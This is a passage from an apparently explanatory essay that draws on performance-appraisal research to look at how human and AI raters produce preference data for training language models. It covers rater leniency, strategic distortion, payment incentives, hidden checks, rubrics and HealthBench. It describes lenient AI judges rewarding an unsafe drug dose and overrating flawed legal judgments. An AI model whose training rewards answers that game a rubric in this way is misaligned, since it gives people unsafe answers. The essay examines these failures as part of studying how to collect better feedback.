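Asking raters to explain their choices, as both HelpSteer projects did, may not reveal which preferences are stable. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) cites research in which experimenters secretly reversed people's answers to moral and political questions. Participants noticed only 33% to 50% of the changes at the time and defended positions they had not taken.

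The feedback format can also distort a test of the finished model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, both from GPT-3.5-Turbo, and used each to select the best of 64 answers. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's answers, the choice-trained model raised the win rate by 11.2 points and the score-trained model raised it by 5.3. When people scored the answers separately, the gains were about 4 and 5 points, respectively. A developer who trains and tests with the same format may therefore overestimate the improvement.

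### Where leniency comes back

Differences in leniency matter again whenever a developer compares ratings from different people. Lambert describes a common way to turn individual scores into preference data, which is to pair the highest-scoring answer to a prompt with a lower-scoring one. If a lenient person scored one answer and a severe person scored the other, the resulting "preference" may reflect only who scored which.

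Harm ratings have the same weakness when a cutoff turns them into a decision. The two halves of the PluriHarms raters were 13 points apart, so one half might rate a prompt 56 and the other 43. With a cutoff of 50, the prompt would count as harmful by the first half's ratings and acceptable by the second's.

Thumbs up and thumbs down are absolute verdicts too, and Lambert mentions a training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, that uses such single verdicts directly. If chatbot users become pickier, as Chatbot Arena's voters did, an unchanged model will get more thumbs down each month, and its developer might look for a fault that doesn't exist.

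Rubrics can bring back differences in leniency when several people share the work. Assigning each criterion to a different rater may reduce halo, but each rater should judge both answers. If one rater checks the facts in answer A and another checks them in answer B, the answer with the stricter rater is at a disadvantage.

Comparisons can bring back range restriction if raters must also say how much better the preferred answer is. In HelpSteer3-Preference, raters from Scale AI often called one answer better or much better, while raters from Translated, the vendor for the multilingual prompts, more often said slightly better. The vendors may have trained their raters differently, or the multilingual prompts may have produced more similar answers. One method in HelpSteer2-Preference gives "much better" three times the weight of "slightly better" in training, so raters who use strong words would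 have more influence on the model.

### Choosing a format

Zhao and colleagues' study offers the cleanest test, because the same specialists scored and compared the same paintings. All five specialists on a panel agreed on 42.4% of the pairs when they compared the paintings directly, but on 28.7% when the researchers converted their scores into choices. Leniency can't explain the difference, because converting each person's scores into choices had already removed its effect. Comparison must also have helped people make finer or more consistent distinctions.

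The improvement took the specialists about 108 hours of comparing, against about 7 hours of scoring, because 50 paintings make a great many pairs. Comparing isn't necessarily quicker per item either. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that comparing gave better agreement but no significant saving in time, since a rater who compares two captions has to read both. A developer with only two answers per prompt has just one pair to compare each time, so comparison is more attractive for AI feedback than for appraisals in a large office.

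For training on answers to the same prompt, comparison therefore seems the better default. Scores are still needed to decide whether an answer is safe enough to release, or whether a model does worse on medicine than on law. Collecting both can also help with training. In HelpSteer2-Preference, a reward model trained on choices weighted by strength of preference scored 92.7 on RewardBench, and one trained first on helpfulness scores and then on those choices scored 93.7. One point is a small gain, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues later stopped using RewardBench because top models exceeded 95% and the preferred answer to some questions could be identified from formatting.

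Zhao and colleagues combined the formats differently, using comparisons to put the paintings in order and then using the few paintings whose scores the specialists agreed on to place that order on the 1-to-5 scale. Two ways of calculating the final scores differed by 0.16 points on average with these reference paintings and by 0.28 without them. An AI developer could similarly collect comparisons for most answers and ask several raters to score a small reference set. Repeating that set in every batch would also show whether the raters were becoming harsher.

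## Why raters who can judge well sometimes do not

Halo and leniency are habits a rater may not notice, but some bad scores are deliberate. A supervisor may know an employee deserves a 2 but give a 4 to protect the employee's raise. If most bad scores are deliberate, as Murphy and Cleveland argued, better scales and more training will help little. People paid to rate AI answers have no colleague to protect, but they want to keep their income, and some ways of checking their work reward them for hiding what they think.

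### What supervisors want from a rating

Murphy and Cleveland sorted supervisors' goals into four kinds. The last column adds the nearest equivalent for someone who rates AI answers.

| Kind of goal | What a supervisor may do | Nearest equivalent in AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | Score someone high to encourage them | Mark down every refusal in the hope that later models will refuse less |
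| Interpersonal | Avoid a quarrel with someone they see every day | None with the answer, but a rater may want to please whoever checks the work |
| Strategic | Make the team, and so its manager, look good | Agree with other raters in order to keep getting work |
| Internalised | Live up to a self-image, like a professor who boasts of rarely giving an A | Score harshly in order to feel like an expert |

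For supervisors, most of these goals push scores up. High scores help avoid conflict and bring the team bigger raises, and few employers reward accuracy or punish inflation. The National Research Council describes theories in which supervisors choose a rating as they would make any ordinary decision, by weighing how likely each consequence is and how much they care about it. A wish to be fair can also distort scores. If an employee got a small raise last year because money was short, her supervisor may score her too high this year to make up for it.

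Some of this distortion may be useful. The council reports the view that brutally frank ratings would probably do more harm than good. An employer can accept an inflated score if it keeps a good employee working well. A developer has less reason to accept false preferences, because it is paying for accurate judgements.

### Evidence that supervisors distort ratings on purpose

The best-known evidence comes from interviews. In 1987 Longenecker, Sims and Gioia reported that executives admitted to manipulating appraisals to get the results they wanted. In interviews that Bjerke and colleagues published the same year, most of the Navy raters said they considered the consequences of a high or low rating before filling in the form, then wrote whatever was most likely to produce the outcome they wanted, such as promotion for a deserving subordinate.

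The National Research Council, which summarises both projects, calls this literature mainly speculative or anecdotal. Interviews can show that raters deliberately distort ratings and what reasons they give, but not how much the scores change as a result. An executive looking back may also present a careless rating as a shrewd one. Employers officially forbid distortion, so other executives may deny it, and few employers help researchers study it. The council found little convincing data on how common distortion is or what causes it. Researchers disagreed about whether employees' anger affects what supervisors write.

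Company records don't rely on what people say about themselves. Artz, Deller and Leonelli (2025) studied an online retailer where some pairs of employees rate each other at the same time. These mutual ratings were higher on average than one-sided ones, as we would expect if people hope for a favour in return. But employees were more likely to rate each other if they were demographically similar, close together in the organisation or under strong incentives to cooperate. Such pairs may give higher ratings because they like each other more or see more of each other's good work. In any case, an AI answer can't return a favour, so this motive should be absent from preference data.

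*Obliterating rating distortions* reports an experiment in which 110 students rated videos of a good and a poor performer, and ten senior managers supplied benchmark scores. The distortions came from the context of the appraisal, not from the students' social value orientation, which is how much a person cares about other people's outcomes relative to their own. Students rating a video have little at stake, but the result suggests that a developer would gain more from changing raters' working conditions than from looking for raters of better character.

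### Ratings for research and ratings for decisions

If supervisors adjust their scores to influence the decisions based on them, they should rate differently when no decision depends on the scores. The National Research Council cites seven studies in which ratings used for decisions such as pay were higher than ratings collected for research or feedback, and three that found no such effect. Many of these studies took place in laboratories.

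Supervisors also agree less when a decision depends on the rating. In a pool of 224 samples, two supervisors' ratings of overall performance correlated .61 on average when researchers collected them for a study, and .45 when the employer used them for personnel decisions. For the core tasks of the job, the figures were .52 and .38. The gap remained among forms with several questions, so longer research forms don't explain it. Speer and colleagues' review, mentioned earlier, is consistent with this.

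These are the strongest numbers in favour of Murphy and Cleveland, and the change they show is large. Suppose research ratings have a total variance of 100, with 61 shared between two supervisors and 39 unshared. The correlation could fall to .45 in two ways. If supervisors hide real differences by giving everyone good scores, the shared variance would have to shrink from 61 to about 32. If each supervisor instead adds private considerations, such as who needs a raise, the unshared variance would have to grow from 39 to about 75. We can't tell from the correlations which of these happened, or in what mixture.

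They also can't prove that motive was the cause, because the two kinds of ratings mostly come from different employers, with different forms and instructions. Even when supervisors have nothing at stake, a figure of .61 leaves nearly two fifths of the variance in their ratings unshared, so motive can't be the whole problem.

Raters can also do worse when their ratings have no consequences. *Examination of Performance Appraisal Behavior Structure* cites research in which raters who believed that rewards depended on their ratings were more lenient but also more motivated and attentive. The same review suggests that supervisors may be more biased when ratings serve only as feedback. People who rate AI answers, like raters in a research study, have no reason to spare the ratee, so we should worry less about leniency and more about inattention.

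### What a paid rater stands to gain or lose

There is little public evidence about the working conditions of preference raters. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk summarise reporting on data work in general, which describes low pay, precarious contracts, high volumes of work and vendors that charge far more than they pay their workers. They note that most of the evidence on psychological strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, not from comparing answers. The examples below use invented figures to show what different payment rules encourage, not how raters actually behave.

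Suppose a platform pays 50 cents per comparison. A rater who spends five minutes checking the facts in each pair earns $6 an hour, while one who skims each pair in a minute earns $30. If the platform also sets a three-minute limit, even raters willing to earn less can't do the five-minute check, and they have to go by what they can see quickly, such as length, layout and tone.

A platform may try to prevent careless work by rewarding agreement. Suppose a rater prefers answer A, expects 60% of the others to pick B, and earns 10 cents for matching one other rater chosen at random. An honest vote for A earns 4 cents on average, and a vote for B earns 6.

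This changes the data in a way that looks like an improvement. Suppose 60% of raters prefer answer B to answer A. Two raters who vote honestly will then agree 52% of the time. If half of those who prefer A vote for B to be safe, B gets 80% of the votes and agreement rises to 68%. The raters look more reliable to the developer, but the reward model learns a reward gap of 1.39 between the answers instead of 0.41. Training on these labels will push the language model much harder towards B than the raters' real preferences justify.

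Raters also need a way to guess what others will choose. If they expect most people to skim, the safe guess is the longer or more confident answer. A rater who takes five minutes to discover that the longer answer is false then loses money both for the extra time and for choosing differently from the other raters.

A developer who wants a model to suit most people might learn something from asking raters what others would prefer. But that should be a separate question from what the raters themselves prefer, because otherwise the developer can't tell their opinions from their guesses about the majority.

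### Hidden check questions

Platforms can instead mix in pairs that already have a reference answer and see whether the rater gets them right. For example, a batch of 200 pairs might contain 10 of these hidden checks, and a rater might have to get at least 8 right.

| Rater | Chance of being right on each check | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 50% | 5% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 80%, if the reference answer is usually longer | 68% |
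| Reads carefully | 84% | 79% |

The checks catch raters who guess, but they hardly distinguish careful raters from those who look only at length. They also fail a careful rater about one time in five. A longer test reduces those mistaken failures, but it does much less to identify raters who look only at length. To catch them, the developer has to choose checks where judging by length gives the wrong answer, such as pairs in which the longer answer contains a clear error.

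The reference answers should also be hard to dispute. If they reflect an expert's taste, raters who want to pass the checks will learn that expert's preferences instead of reporting their own. A rater who can't tell which items are checks, and who may lose all future work by failing them, has reason to treat every pair as a test of what the client wants.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Pay per task also gives raters a reason to let an AI do the work. A rater can paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice in seconds. Agreement checks and hidden questions will not reliably catch this, because a good chatbot may pass them more easily than an honest person.

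Raters who secretly use the same chatbot no longer give the developer independent judgments. Suppose that five people judge each pair, and that 40% of all raters use a chatbot that always gives the same verdict on a given pair. On 32% of pairs, at least three of the five votes will come from the chatbot, enough to decide the majority. The chatbot's preferences may also differ from people's. In the study of feedback on students' work described earlier, the AI judge scored AI-written feedback higher than the human raters did.

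Developers also use AI judges openly. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o rated some of the comparisons used to train Tulu 3, a family of language models, and that a model trained on such judgements may pick up a habit from raters who never worked on it. A developer who chooses an AI judge can test it for bias and record which labels it produced. But if raters use one secretly, the developer pays human wages for AI labels and may later treat them as human when checking whether AI judges agree with people. Fast answers are weak evidence of secret use, since a rater can wait before clicking. Asking the rater to explain a few choices in a live conversation would be a better test, though an expensive one.

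### Can a payment reward honesty?

One way to repair the matching payment is to pay more for agreeing on an unpopular choice. Suppose that in pairs of a certain kind, say a short plain answer (A) against a long formatted one (B), 30% of raters usually pick A. The platform divides 3 cents by the usual share of the choice on which two raters match:

payment for matching on A = 3 / 0.30 = 10 cents

payment for matching on B = 3 / 0.70 = 4.3 cents

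A rater who prefers A in one pair takes this as a sign that A is unusually good, and now expects 40% of the other raters to pick it too. Voting for A earns 0.40 × 10 = 4 cents on average, while voting for B earns 0.60 × 4.3 = 2.6 cents, so the rater earns more by voting honestly.

The method works only if a rater who prefers A therefore expects its share to be above the usual 30%. A rater who knows their taste is eccentric would still expect 30%, and would earn 3 cents either way. The platform also has to know the usual share, which is hard when every pair is new. Raters who talk to each other could agree to always pick the shorter answer and collect 10 cents every time. The payment usefully corrects simple matching, but it would need a trial with real raters before anyone relied on it.

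### Answering for a judgement

An employer can also make raters explain themselves. Whether this helps depends on what they know about the views of the person they answer to. *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings* (1993) summarises the psychologist Philip Tetlock's work on decisions in general. Accountable people shift towards the other person's view if they know it, but think more carefully and in more complex ways if they don't.

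The same shift towards a known view should appear in AI feedback. A vendor who tells raters that the client likes concise answers, and then reviews their work, will get votes for concise answers. Sometimes the client wants this, and the preference then belongs in the written instructions. But if the client wants to find out what the raters themselves think, the vendor should not tell them the client's preference.

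Tetlock found that accountable people may also rationalise a decision they have already made. Raters should therefore know before they choose that somebody may ask for their reasons, since the benefit comes from the extra thought beforehand. Even then, a fluent explanation is weak evidence of a real preference, because people can defend positions they never took.

Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where people explain how they reached a judgement, from outcome accountability, where only the result counts. Many have warned that outcome accountability leads to poor judgement. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) qualify that warning. They randomly assigned more than a thousand people in a ten-month forecasting tournament to different kinds of accountability, and found that outcome accountability had long-term benefits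 in an uncertain, changing environment.

Forecasters eventually find out what happened. A rater who judges whether a program runs or a date is correct could also be held accountable for being right. When a rater chooses between two condolence letters, no later event shows whether the choice was right, and agreement with the majority is a poor substitute. It makes more sense to ask whether the rater read both letters and can give a reason that fits them.

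### Strained raters

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that working conditions could also change what raters sincerely prefer. They suggest that raters under sustained strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional validation and postpone practical advice. The strain might come from distressing prompts in the comparisons or from earlier safety work for the same vendor. Their paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but reports no results.

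Its calculations show why a modest effect would matter. If a fraction f of labels comes from strained raters, and strain raises their chance of picking the comforting answer by δ, then the share of votes for that answer rises by f × δ. With f = 0.20 and δ = 0.15, the share rises by 3 percentage points, so votes on an evenly matched pair would split 53 to 47, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. That gap would hardly change a language model trained with a heavy penalty for drifting. With the weak penalty from the first section (β = 0.1), a model that started by giving each answer half the time would give the comforting one about 77% of the time after training.

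Hiring more people under the same conditions would not remove the shift, and it would improve the precision of the data less than one might expect. If raters work in groups of n and their judgements within a group correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent judgements falls by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of only .1, the factor is 20.9, so 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured ρ for preference raters, so .1 is an illustration.

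The most direct test would follow individual raters to see whether they favor validating answers more as they read more distressing material. Only developers and vendors have the records needed for this. The analysis would also have to control for changes in the topics, models and instructions, any of which could produce the same shift. If the shift disappeared after these corrections, the hypothesis would lose support.

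The paper's proposed pilot would instead use public models, collecting five answers to each of 200 prompts from three training stages of a Tulu 3 model and measuring features such as how early an answer offers comfort. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say this would test their measuring instrument but could not show that rater strain caused any patterns in the answers. A model might offer comfort early because the company wanted a warm chatbot. Until someone runs the direct test, strain is a good reason to record raters' workload and breaks, but it is too early to correct labels for it.

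### Remedies that fit paid raters

In 1965 Meyer, Kay and French proposed that employers use separate systems for deciding rewards and for giving feedback, but few did. A 1989 survey by Cleveland and colleagues documented 20 uses of appraisal, and most organisations combined many of them. Separation is much easier in AI feedback. A vendor can judge raters by their answers to hidden checks and their consistency on repeated items, and promise that the remaining labels will never affect pay. Raters still won't know which items are checks, so the promise works only if the checks have clear answers that an honest rater would give anyway.

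Paying raters by the hour removes the reward for rushing. In the example above, the skimming rater would no longer earn $24 an hour more than the careful one. But hourly pay doesn't make anyone careful, since skimming still takes less effort and raters can also work slowly. Some review of the work is still needed.

In performance appraisal, the equivalent of expert review is the calibration committee, a group of managers who review supervisors' ratings. *The Role of Calibration Committees in Subjective Performance Evaluation Systems* used data from a large multinational and found that the company's committees changed 25% of ratings, with downward changes more frequent and larger than upward ones. The committees tended to lower the ratings of generous supervisors and raise those of harsh ones, which made ratings more consistent. But consistent ratings can still be inaccurate, and a committee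 that moves everyone towards the average would wrongly penalise a supervisor with an excellent team. An expert who audits AI feedback should therefore examine the two answers before seeing how others voted.

A random audit can be fairly small if the rater has little to gain from carelessness. Suppose that experts review 2% of comparisons and recognise skimmed work half the time. A rater who skims 60 pairs an hour gets caught 0.6 times an hour on average. If raters are paid per task, skimming earns an extra $24 an hour, so the penalty each time would have to exceed $40, the pay for 80 comparisons. A penalty that large would frighten honest raters too, because experts also make mistakes, and it would encourage everyone to guess what the expert likes. Auditing 10% of the work would lower the necessary penalty to $8. If the vendor pays for time, the audit only has to outweigh the effort of reading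 carefully, and a warning or some retraining may be enough.

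## Rubrics and rating scales: what better forms can and cannot do

A supervisor who wants to rate fairly still has to decide what a 4 means. If one supervisor gives a 4 for solid work and another reserves it for outstanding work, their scores will differ even when they agree about the employee. Psychologists spent decades trying to solve this problem with better forms. They found that layout matters little, but carefully defining good and bad work seems to help. AI developers now write similar definitions in their rubrics.

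### Five kinds of form

The table shows how each main type of form might ask about an employee who handles complaints.

| Form | What the supervisor sees |
|---|---|
| Graphic scale | "Handling complaints: poor 1 2 3 4 5 excellent" |
| Behaviourally anchored scale | The same line with examples beside the levels, such as "rings the customer back the same day with a solution" at 5 and "tells the customer to call someone else" at 1 |
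| Behavioural observation scale | "Rings customers back the same day: almost never 1 2 3 4 5 almost always", followed by similar lines for other behaviour |
| Mixed standard scale | A good, an average and a poor example, shuffled among examples of other qualities; the supervisor marks the employee as better than, equal to or worse than each |
| Forced-choice scale | "Which describes her best: stays calm with angry customers, learns new products quickly, or keeps careful notes?" |

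Graphic scales came first. Patricia Smith and L. M. Kendall introduced anchored scales in 1963 to give raters more guidance, and Gary Latham and Kenneth Wexley proposed observation scales in 1977.

The last two forms hide the scale from the supervisor. On a mixed standard scale, which Blanz and Ghiselli proposed in 1972, the supervisor compares an employee with examples of good and poor performance, and somebody else works out the score. The form also exposes some careless ratings, because nobody can be better than the good example and worse than the poor one. On a forced-choice scale, all the statements sound equally flattering but count differently towards the score, so a supervisor who wants to inflate it can't easily tell which to pick. Raters of AI answers have less reason to favour an anonymous text than supervisors have to favour an employee, so hiding the scale from them would bring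 less benefit.

### How to build an anchored scale

Designers of an anchored scale test each example on people who know the job before it goes on the form. The usual steps are:

1. **Collect incidents.** People who know the job describe specific occasions when somebody did part of it very well or very badly. According to the National Research Council, researchers who used this technique on military officers' jobs collected more than 3,000 descriptions.
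2. **Sort them into qualities.** One group puts similar incidents together and writes a definition for each pile, such as "handling complaints" or "product knowledge".
3. **Have a second group re-sort them.** These people get the definitions and the shuffled incidents, and put each incident where they think it belongs. Designers drop an incident unless enough people return it to its original pile. The cutoff is often between 50% and 75%.
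4. **Scale them.** Experts rate how good or bad the behaviour in each remaining incident is, usually on five to nine points.
5. **Keep those that people place alike.** Designers drop incidents whose ratings vary too much, for example those with a standard deviation of 1.5 or more. The rest go on the scale at their average rating.

Suppose 20 supervisors re-sort an incident in which an employee invented a refund rule to get rid of a customer. Nine put it under complaints, eight under honesty and three under product knowledge. Because no category gets more than 45% of the supervisors, the incident is dropped from the form. If it had stayed, supervisors would have disagreed about which quality it illustrated, and some of that disagreement would have affected employees' scores.

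### Why better forms disappointed

In 1980, Landy and Farr called for a halt to research on rating formats, and later reviews largely agreed with them. The National Research Council cites three reviews, published between 1980 and 1988, which concluded that the type of scale has very little effect on the quality of ratings as long as the traits being rated and the scale's anchors are clear. Supervisors who remember only a general opinion of an employee can express it on any form.

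The condition about clear qualities and anchors is important. In some of the studies, researchers used the procedure for anchored scales to define the qualities on every form they compared. They were therefore comparing ways of presenting the same careful definitions, as the council points out in a footnote. Such studies can show that layout hardly matters, but they can't show that careful definition is useless.

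Landy and Farr's review also found that a scale's reliability gains nothing beyond five points and falls with fewer than three or more than nine. The 100-point scales in PRISM and PluriHarms are far outside that range. A five-point scale would have hidden many of the 15-point inconsistencies that Ghafouri and colleagues counted, although the raters would have been no surer of their opinions. Five points can also be too few for comparing similar answers, as the tied scores in HelpSteer2-Preference suggest. Adding points can record small differences, but asking raters to choose between the answers is probably better.

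Anchors can also do harm. The council reports some evidence that raters notice only the behaviour on the scale and miss other things that matter. A supervisor whose form mentions returning calls may start counting returned calls and overlook an employee who prevents complaints.

Some evidence favours anchored scales. In 1973 Campbell and colleagues had store managers and assistant managers rate 537 department store managers, both on anchored scales and by marking how often each behaviour occurred. The anchored scales produced less halo and leniency, and distinguished better between qualities. The raters had helped to write the scales, which took a great deal of time, but they felt they understood the job better afterwards. In a 1978 laboratory study by Walter Borman, raters used carefully designed anchored scales to judge videotaped performances. Their ratings correlated with experts' scores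 at .69 for managers and .64 for recruiters.

Goffin's relative percentile method and Borman's computerised scale build a standard of comparison into the form, and they have also done better than conventional scales. So format can matter somewhat, but even good examples may not make raters equally strict. The painting specialists in Zhao and colleagues' study had example paintings to consult, and their average scores still differed widely.

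### What written principles leave open

Developers give raters guidelines or lists of principles, such as "be accurate" or "respect privacy", to show them what to look for. In Constitutional AI, a method from Anthropic, an AI model compares answers using a list of this kind. Such a list resembles an appraisal form that names the qualities but has no anchors, and it doesn't specify how much each quality should count.

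*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) calls this freedom "alignment discretion". In its example, a user feels tired, has trouble concentrating and asks why. Three reasonable principles are to be accurate, refer people to experts and reduce anxiety. A rater who cares most about anxiety may choose an answer that says the user is healthy, while one who cares most about referral will choose the answer that sends the user to a doctor, and both can say they followed the guidelines.

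Buyl and colleagues examined two datasets of human choices about safety, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and sorted the pairs of answers into three groups. In some pairs all the relevant principles favour the same answer, in others the principles conflict, and in the rest no principle decides the matter. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026), which discusses the findings, says that a large portion of such data falls into the last two groups, where raters have to use their own judgement. Annotators also disagreed on some pairs where the principles all favoured the same answer. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary, and *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* suggests that people misread or ignored the principles. But some annotators may have had a good reason that was missing from the list of principles, and a developer could only find this out by asking them.

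Discretion affects ratings even when a computer does the rating. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, used AI models to derive principles from three sets of preference data, then tested how well those principles predicted choices. They chose between each pair of answers in two ways. One method counted each principle as an equal vote, and the other gave a language model the whole list and asked it to choose, which left the model to decide which principles mattered. The two methods chose the same answer only 73% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

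The researchers then tried something close to steps 3 and 5 of the procedure for anchored scales. They tested each principle on sample pairs, dropped those that rarely applied or often predicted the wrong choice, and had a model rewrite borderline ones after showing it where they had succeeded and failed. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78%. Voting's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose from 60.7% to 64.6%, while the language model's barely improved, from 64.5% to 65.5%. The clearer principles mostly made the result depend less on the judge's own interpretation, and both methods still mispredicted more than a third of people's choices.

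Instructions on how to interpret a rule can also help. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave 56 rules to five AI judges, who disagreed about a significant number of them but disagreed less after receiving guidance on interpretation. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) proposes pairing principles with varied examples, because an instruction to be "just" gives little guidance on its own. Smith and Kendall had the same idea about job qualities. The appraisal evidence suggests that developers should also check whether people agree on what the examples illustrate, and include enough variety that raters don't look only for what the examples mention.

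### Physicians and yes-or-no items

In many newer rubrics, the rater answers yes-or-no questions written for a single prompt. HealthBench, OpenAI's test of 5,000 health conversations, is the best-known example. Physicians wrote its roughly 48,000 criteria. According to *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025), each item has a criterion, a point value, and a mark for whether the answer met the criterion. The points run from −10 to +10, so an answer can lose points for doing something harmful.

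*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyses how well physicians agree when they apply such items. It covers 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that recur across conversations. Exactly two physicians judged nearly every case, and physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Physicians agreed 77.5% of the time, but they would have agreed about 65% of the time by chance, because they marked 77% of items as met. Their agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of roughly .36, well below the .65 for two supervisors. The comparison is unfair to the physicians, because a yes-or-no answer to one question carries less information than an overall rating, and some random disagreement cancels out when a developer adds up many items. Still, the physicians' results show that experts can disagree a lot about a single written criterion.

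Differences in individual strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in the physicians' marks, and the criterion itself accounted for another 15.8%. The rest depended on the particular case, which includes real differences between answers as well as disagreement and chance. By comparison, supervisors' overall generosity explained 17% to 22% of the variance in one of Jackson and colleagues' samples. Specific questions may give raters less room to be generous, though Borgohain and Mariathas warn that yes-or-no marks may also conceal differences in strictness.

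Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where nothing was uncertain and 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain. A criterion such as "recommends the right dose" is hard to apply if the user hasn't mentioned their weight. Developers could reduce some disagreement by adding the missing details or by saying in the rubric what a good answer does without them. The gain would probably be modest, since these categories of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

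### Rubrics as rewards

Since 2025, developers have used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. Rubrics are most useful where no program can check the answer, though *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) also cites research in which combining rubrics with automatic checks worked better than using either alone.

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had AI models write a separate rubric for each of about 20,000 medical prompts, working from a reference answer. The rubrics averaged 7.5 items each. A judge model then marks each item as met or not met, and the reward is:

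reward = total weight of the items met / total weight of all items

The researchers gave essential items a weight of 1.0, important items 0.7 and optional items 0.3. Items about avoiding a common mistake got 0.9.

One of their prompts is about how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours to a patient with dangerously acidic blood. In the reference answer, the calculated total is 780 units, but the recommended starting dose is about 150. The rubric has two essential items (using the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important ones, one optional one and one about overcorrection, so the weights add up to 5.3.

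Suppose a brief answer gives only the safe dose. It earns 1.0 for the dose and 0.9 for avoiding overcorrection, so its reward is 1.9/5.3, or 0.36. A second answer uses the formula and the patient's data correctly, then recommends all 780 units with no warning. It earns 1.0 and 0.7, so its reward is 1.7/5.3, or 0.32. Another important item requires the calculation steps "before noting the adjusted dose for safety". If a lenient judge accepts the steps without the adjusted dose, the second answer's reward rises to 0.45, and training favours it over the safe one.

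*SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of how people and AI models grade legal answers, describes a similar failure in a Polish study of three AI-written legal judgments. An AI judge given the examiners' criteria and the correct analysis scored the judgments 85 to 90 out of 100. The human examiners had failed all three for fundamental errors, giving them 8 to 37 points. Nagl recommends that rubric writers decide in advance which errors should lower the final grade, whatever else the answer gets right. That would fix the bicarbonate example, but nobody has tested whether it would have fixed the Polish one.

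Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with several kinds of reward and tested each version on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts. In each case in the table, the judge gave the whole answer one score from 1 to 10, but the material it was given to work from differed.

| What the judge had | HealthBench score after training |
|---|---|
| No guidance | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
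| Items an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Items physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Items an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

The reference answer alone produced about two thirds of the total improvement. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) found something similar when AI judges graded the same answers with different guidance. Their reliability was .880 with the full rubric and .888 with only the official answer. These judges may have benefited mainly from knowing what a correct answer contains.

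The table also suggests that an AI with a good reference answer can write rubric items about as useful as a physician's. But HealthBench is itself a set of rubrics, so training on rubrics resembles practising for the test. In a separate experiment, rubric training improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, by up to 7% relative to unguided scores. This gain is smaller, but it is better evidence of real learning.

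Other developers still pay experts to write the items. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), from the data company Surge AI, describes a test with 1,559 expert-written criteria for 75 prompts, or about 21 each. It recommends making items as small as is practical and judging whether an answer meets the intention behind an item rather than its literal wording. Training on such rubrics also improved results on tests that other teams had designed, but the researchers have not yet determined which of their rules caused the improvement.

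### Items or one overall judgement?

A judge can use a list of items without adding them up. Gunjal and colleagues found that a single score from a judge who had read the items worked better overall than a weighted sum. A judge giving one score can let a dangerous dose decide the score, even if a sum would count it as only a couple of missed items. A fixed list of general items for every prompt, such as "is concise", did worse than items written for each prompt.

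The most direct test with people is *JudgmentBench*, in which 51 lawyers evaluated AI-written work on 30 legal tasks. The work had three intended levels of quality. The lawyers scored it on some tasks with rubrics that legal experts had written, and made pairwise comparisons on others. When the researchers pooled the judgements for each task, the order from comparisons had an average correlation of .91 with the intended order, compared with only .15 for the order from rubric scores. Comparisons were also faster, taking a median of 1.9 minutes, compared with 4.7 for rubric scoring.

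For individual judgements the gap was smaller. Comparisons favoured the better piece 67% of the time, and rubric scores 54%. The researchers linked two thirds of the advantage to length. If all of that share was undeserved, comparisons would have been right only about 56% of the time, though rubric scores may have benefited from length too. Nagl adds that nobody had tested these rubrics on graded answers beforehand. About three quarters of the item-by-item comparisons between quality levels were ties, so many items were measuring something that hardly differed between the levels. A re-sorting and scaling exercise might have revealed this before the lawyers spent their time on it.

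Rubrics look more useful in studies of law exams. In one German study that Nagl reviews, the spread between human graders was 5.25 points on an 18-point scale without a marking scheme and 2.94 points with one, although different groups did the grading. On four American law exams, a professor's rubric raised an AI judge's correlation with the professor's own grades from .66–.80 to .78–.93. Asking the judge to score each element separately did not improve the correlation further. Nagl also reports that yes-or-no items usually produce the most agreement, but notes that coarse marks increase agreement partly by discarding information.

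For most preference data, then, a sensible procedure is to give raters a reference answer and a short list of items to mark for each prompt, then ask for one overall verdict. Their marks would also help the developer see why they chose as they did. This hybrid has worked well with AI judges, but it still needs a proper trial with human raters, whose overall verdicts may bring back the halo effect and a preference for longer answers.

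### A five-point scale for uncertainty

Suppose a developer wants raters to score whether an answer states its uncertainty correctly. The developer collects answers to a question with one settled part and one unsettled part: when did Vesuvius bury Pompeii, and how many people died? After sorting and scaling, the form might look like this:

| Score | Anchor |
|---|---|
| 5 | "It happened in AD 79. Nobody knows how many people died, because no record of the deaths survives." |
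| 4 | "It happened in AD 79. Nobody knows exactly how many people died." |
| 3 | "It may have happened in about AD 79. Nobody knows exactly how many people died." |
| 2 | "It happened in AD 79 and killed 2,000 people." |
| 1 | "It happened in AD 79. Records prove that exactly 2,000 people died." |

The best answer states the date with confidence and explains why the number is uncertain. The third anchor casts doubt on a date that historians know, the second presents an estimate as a fact, and the lowest supports the estimate with made-up evidence.

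Now take two answers to a user who has been sleeping badly and asks why they feel tired:

- **Answer A:** "Poor sleep makes people tired, and that is all this is. You are not ill."
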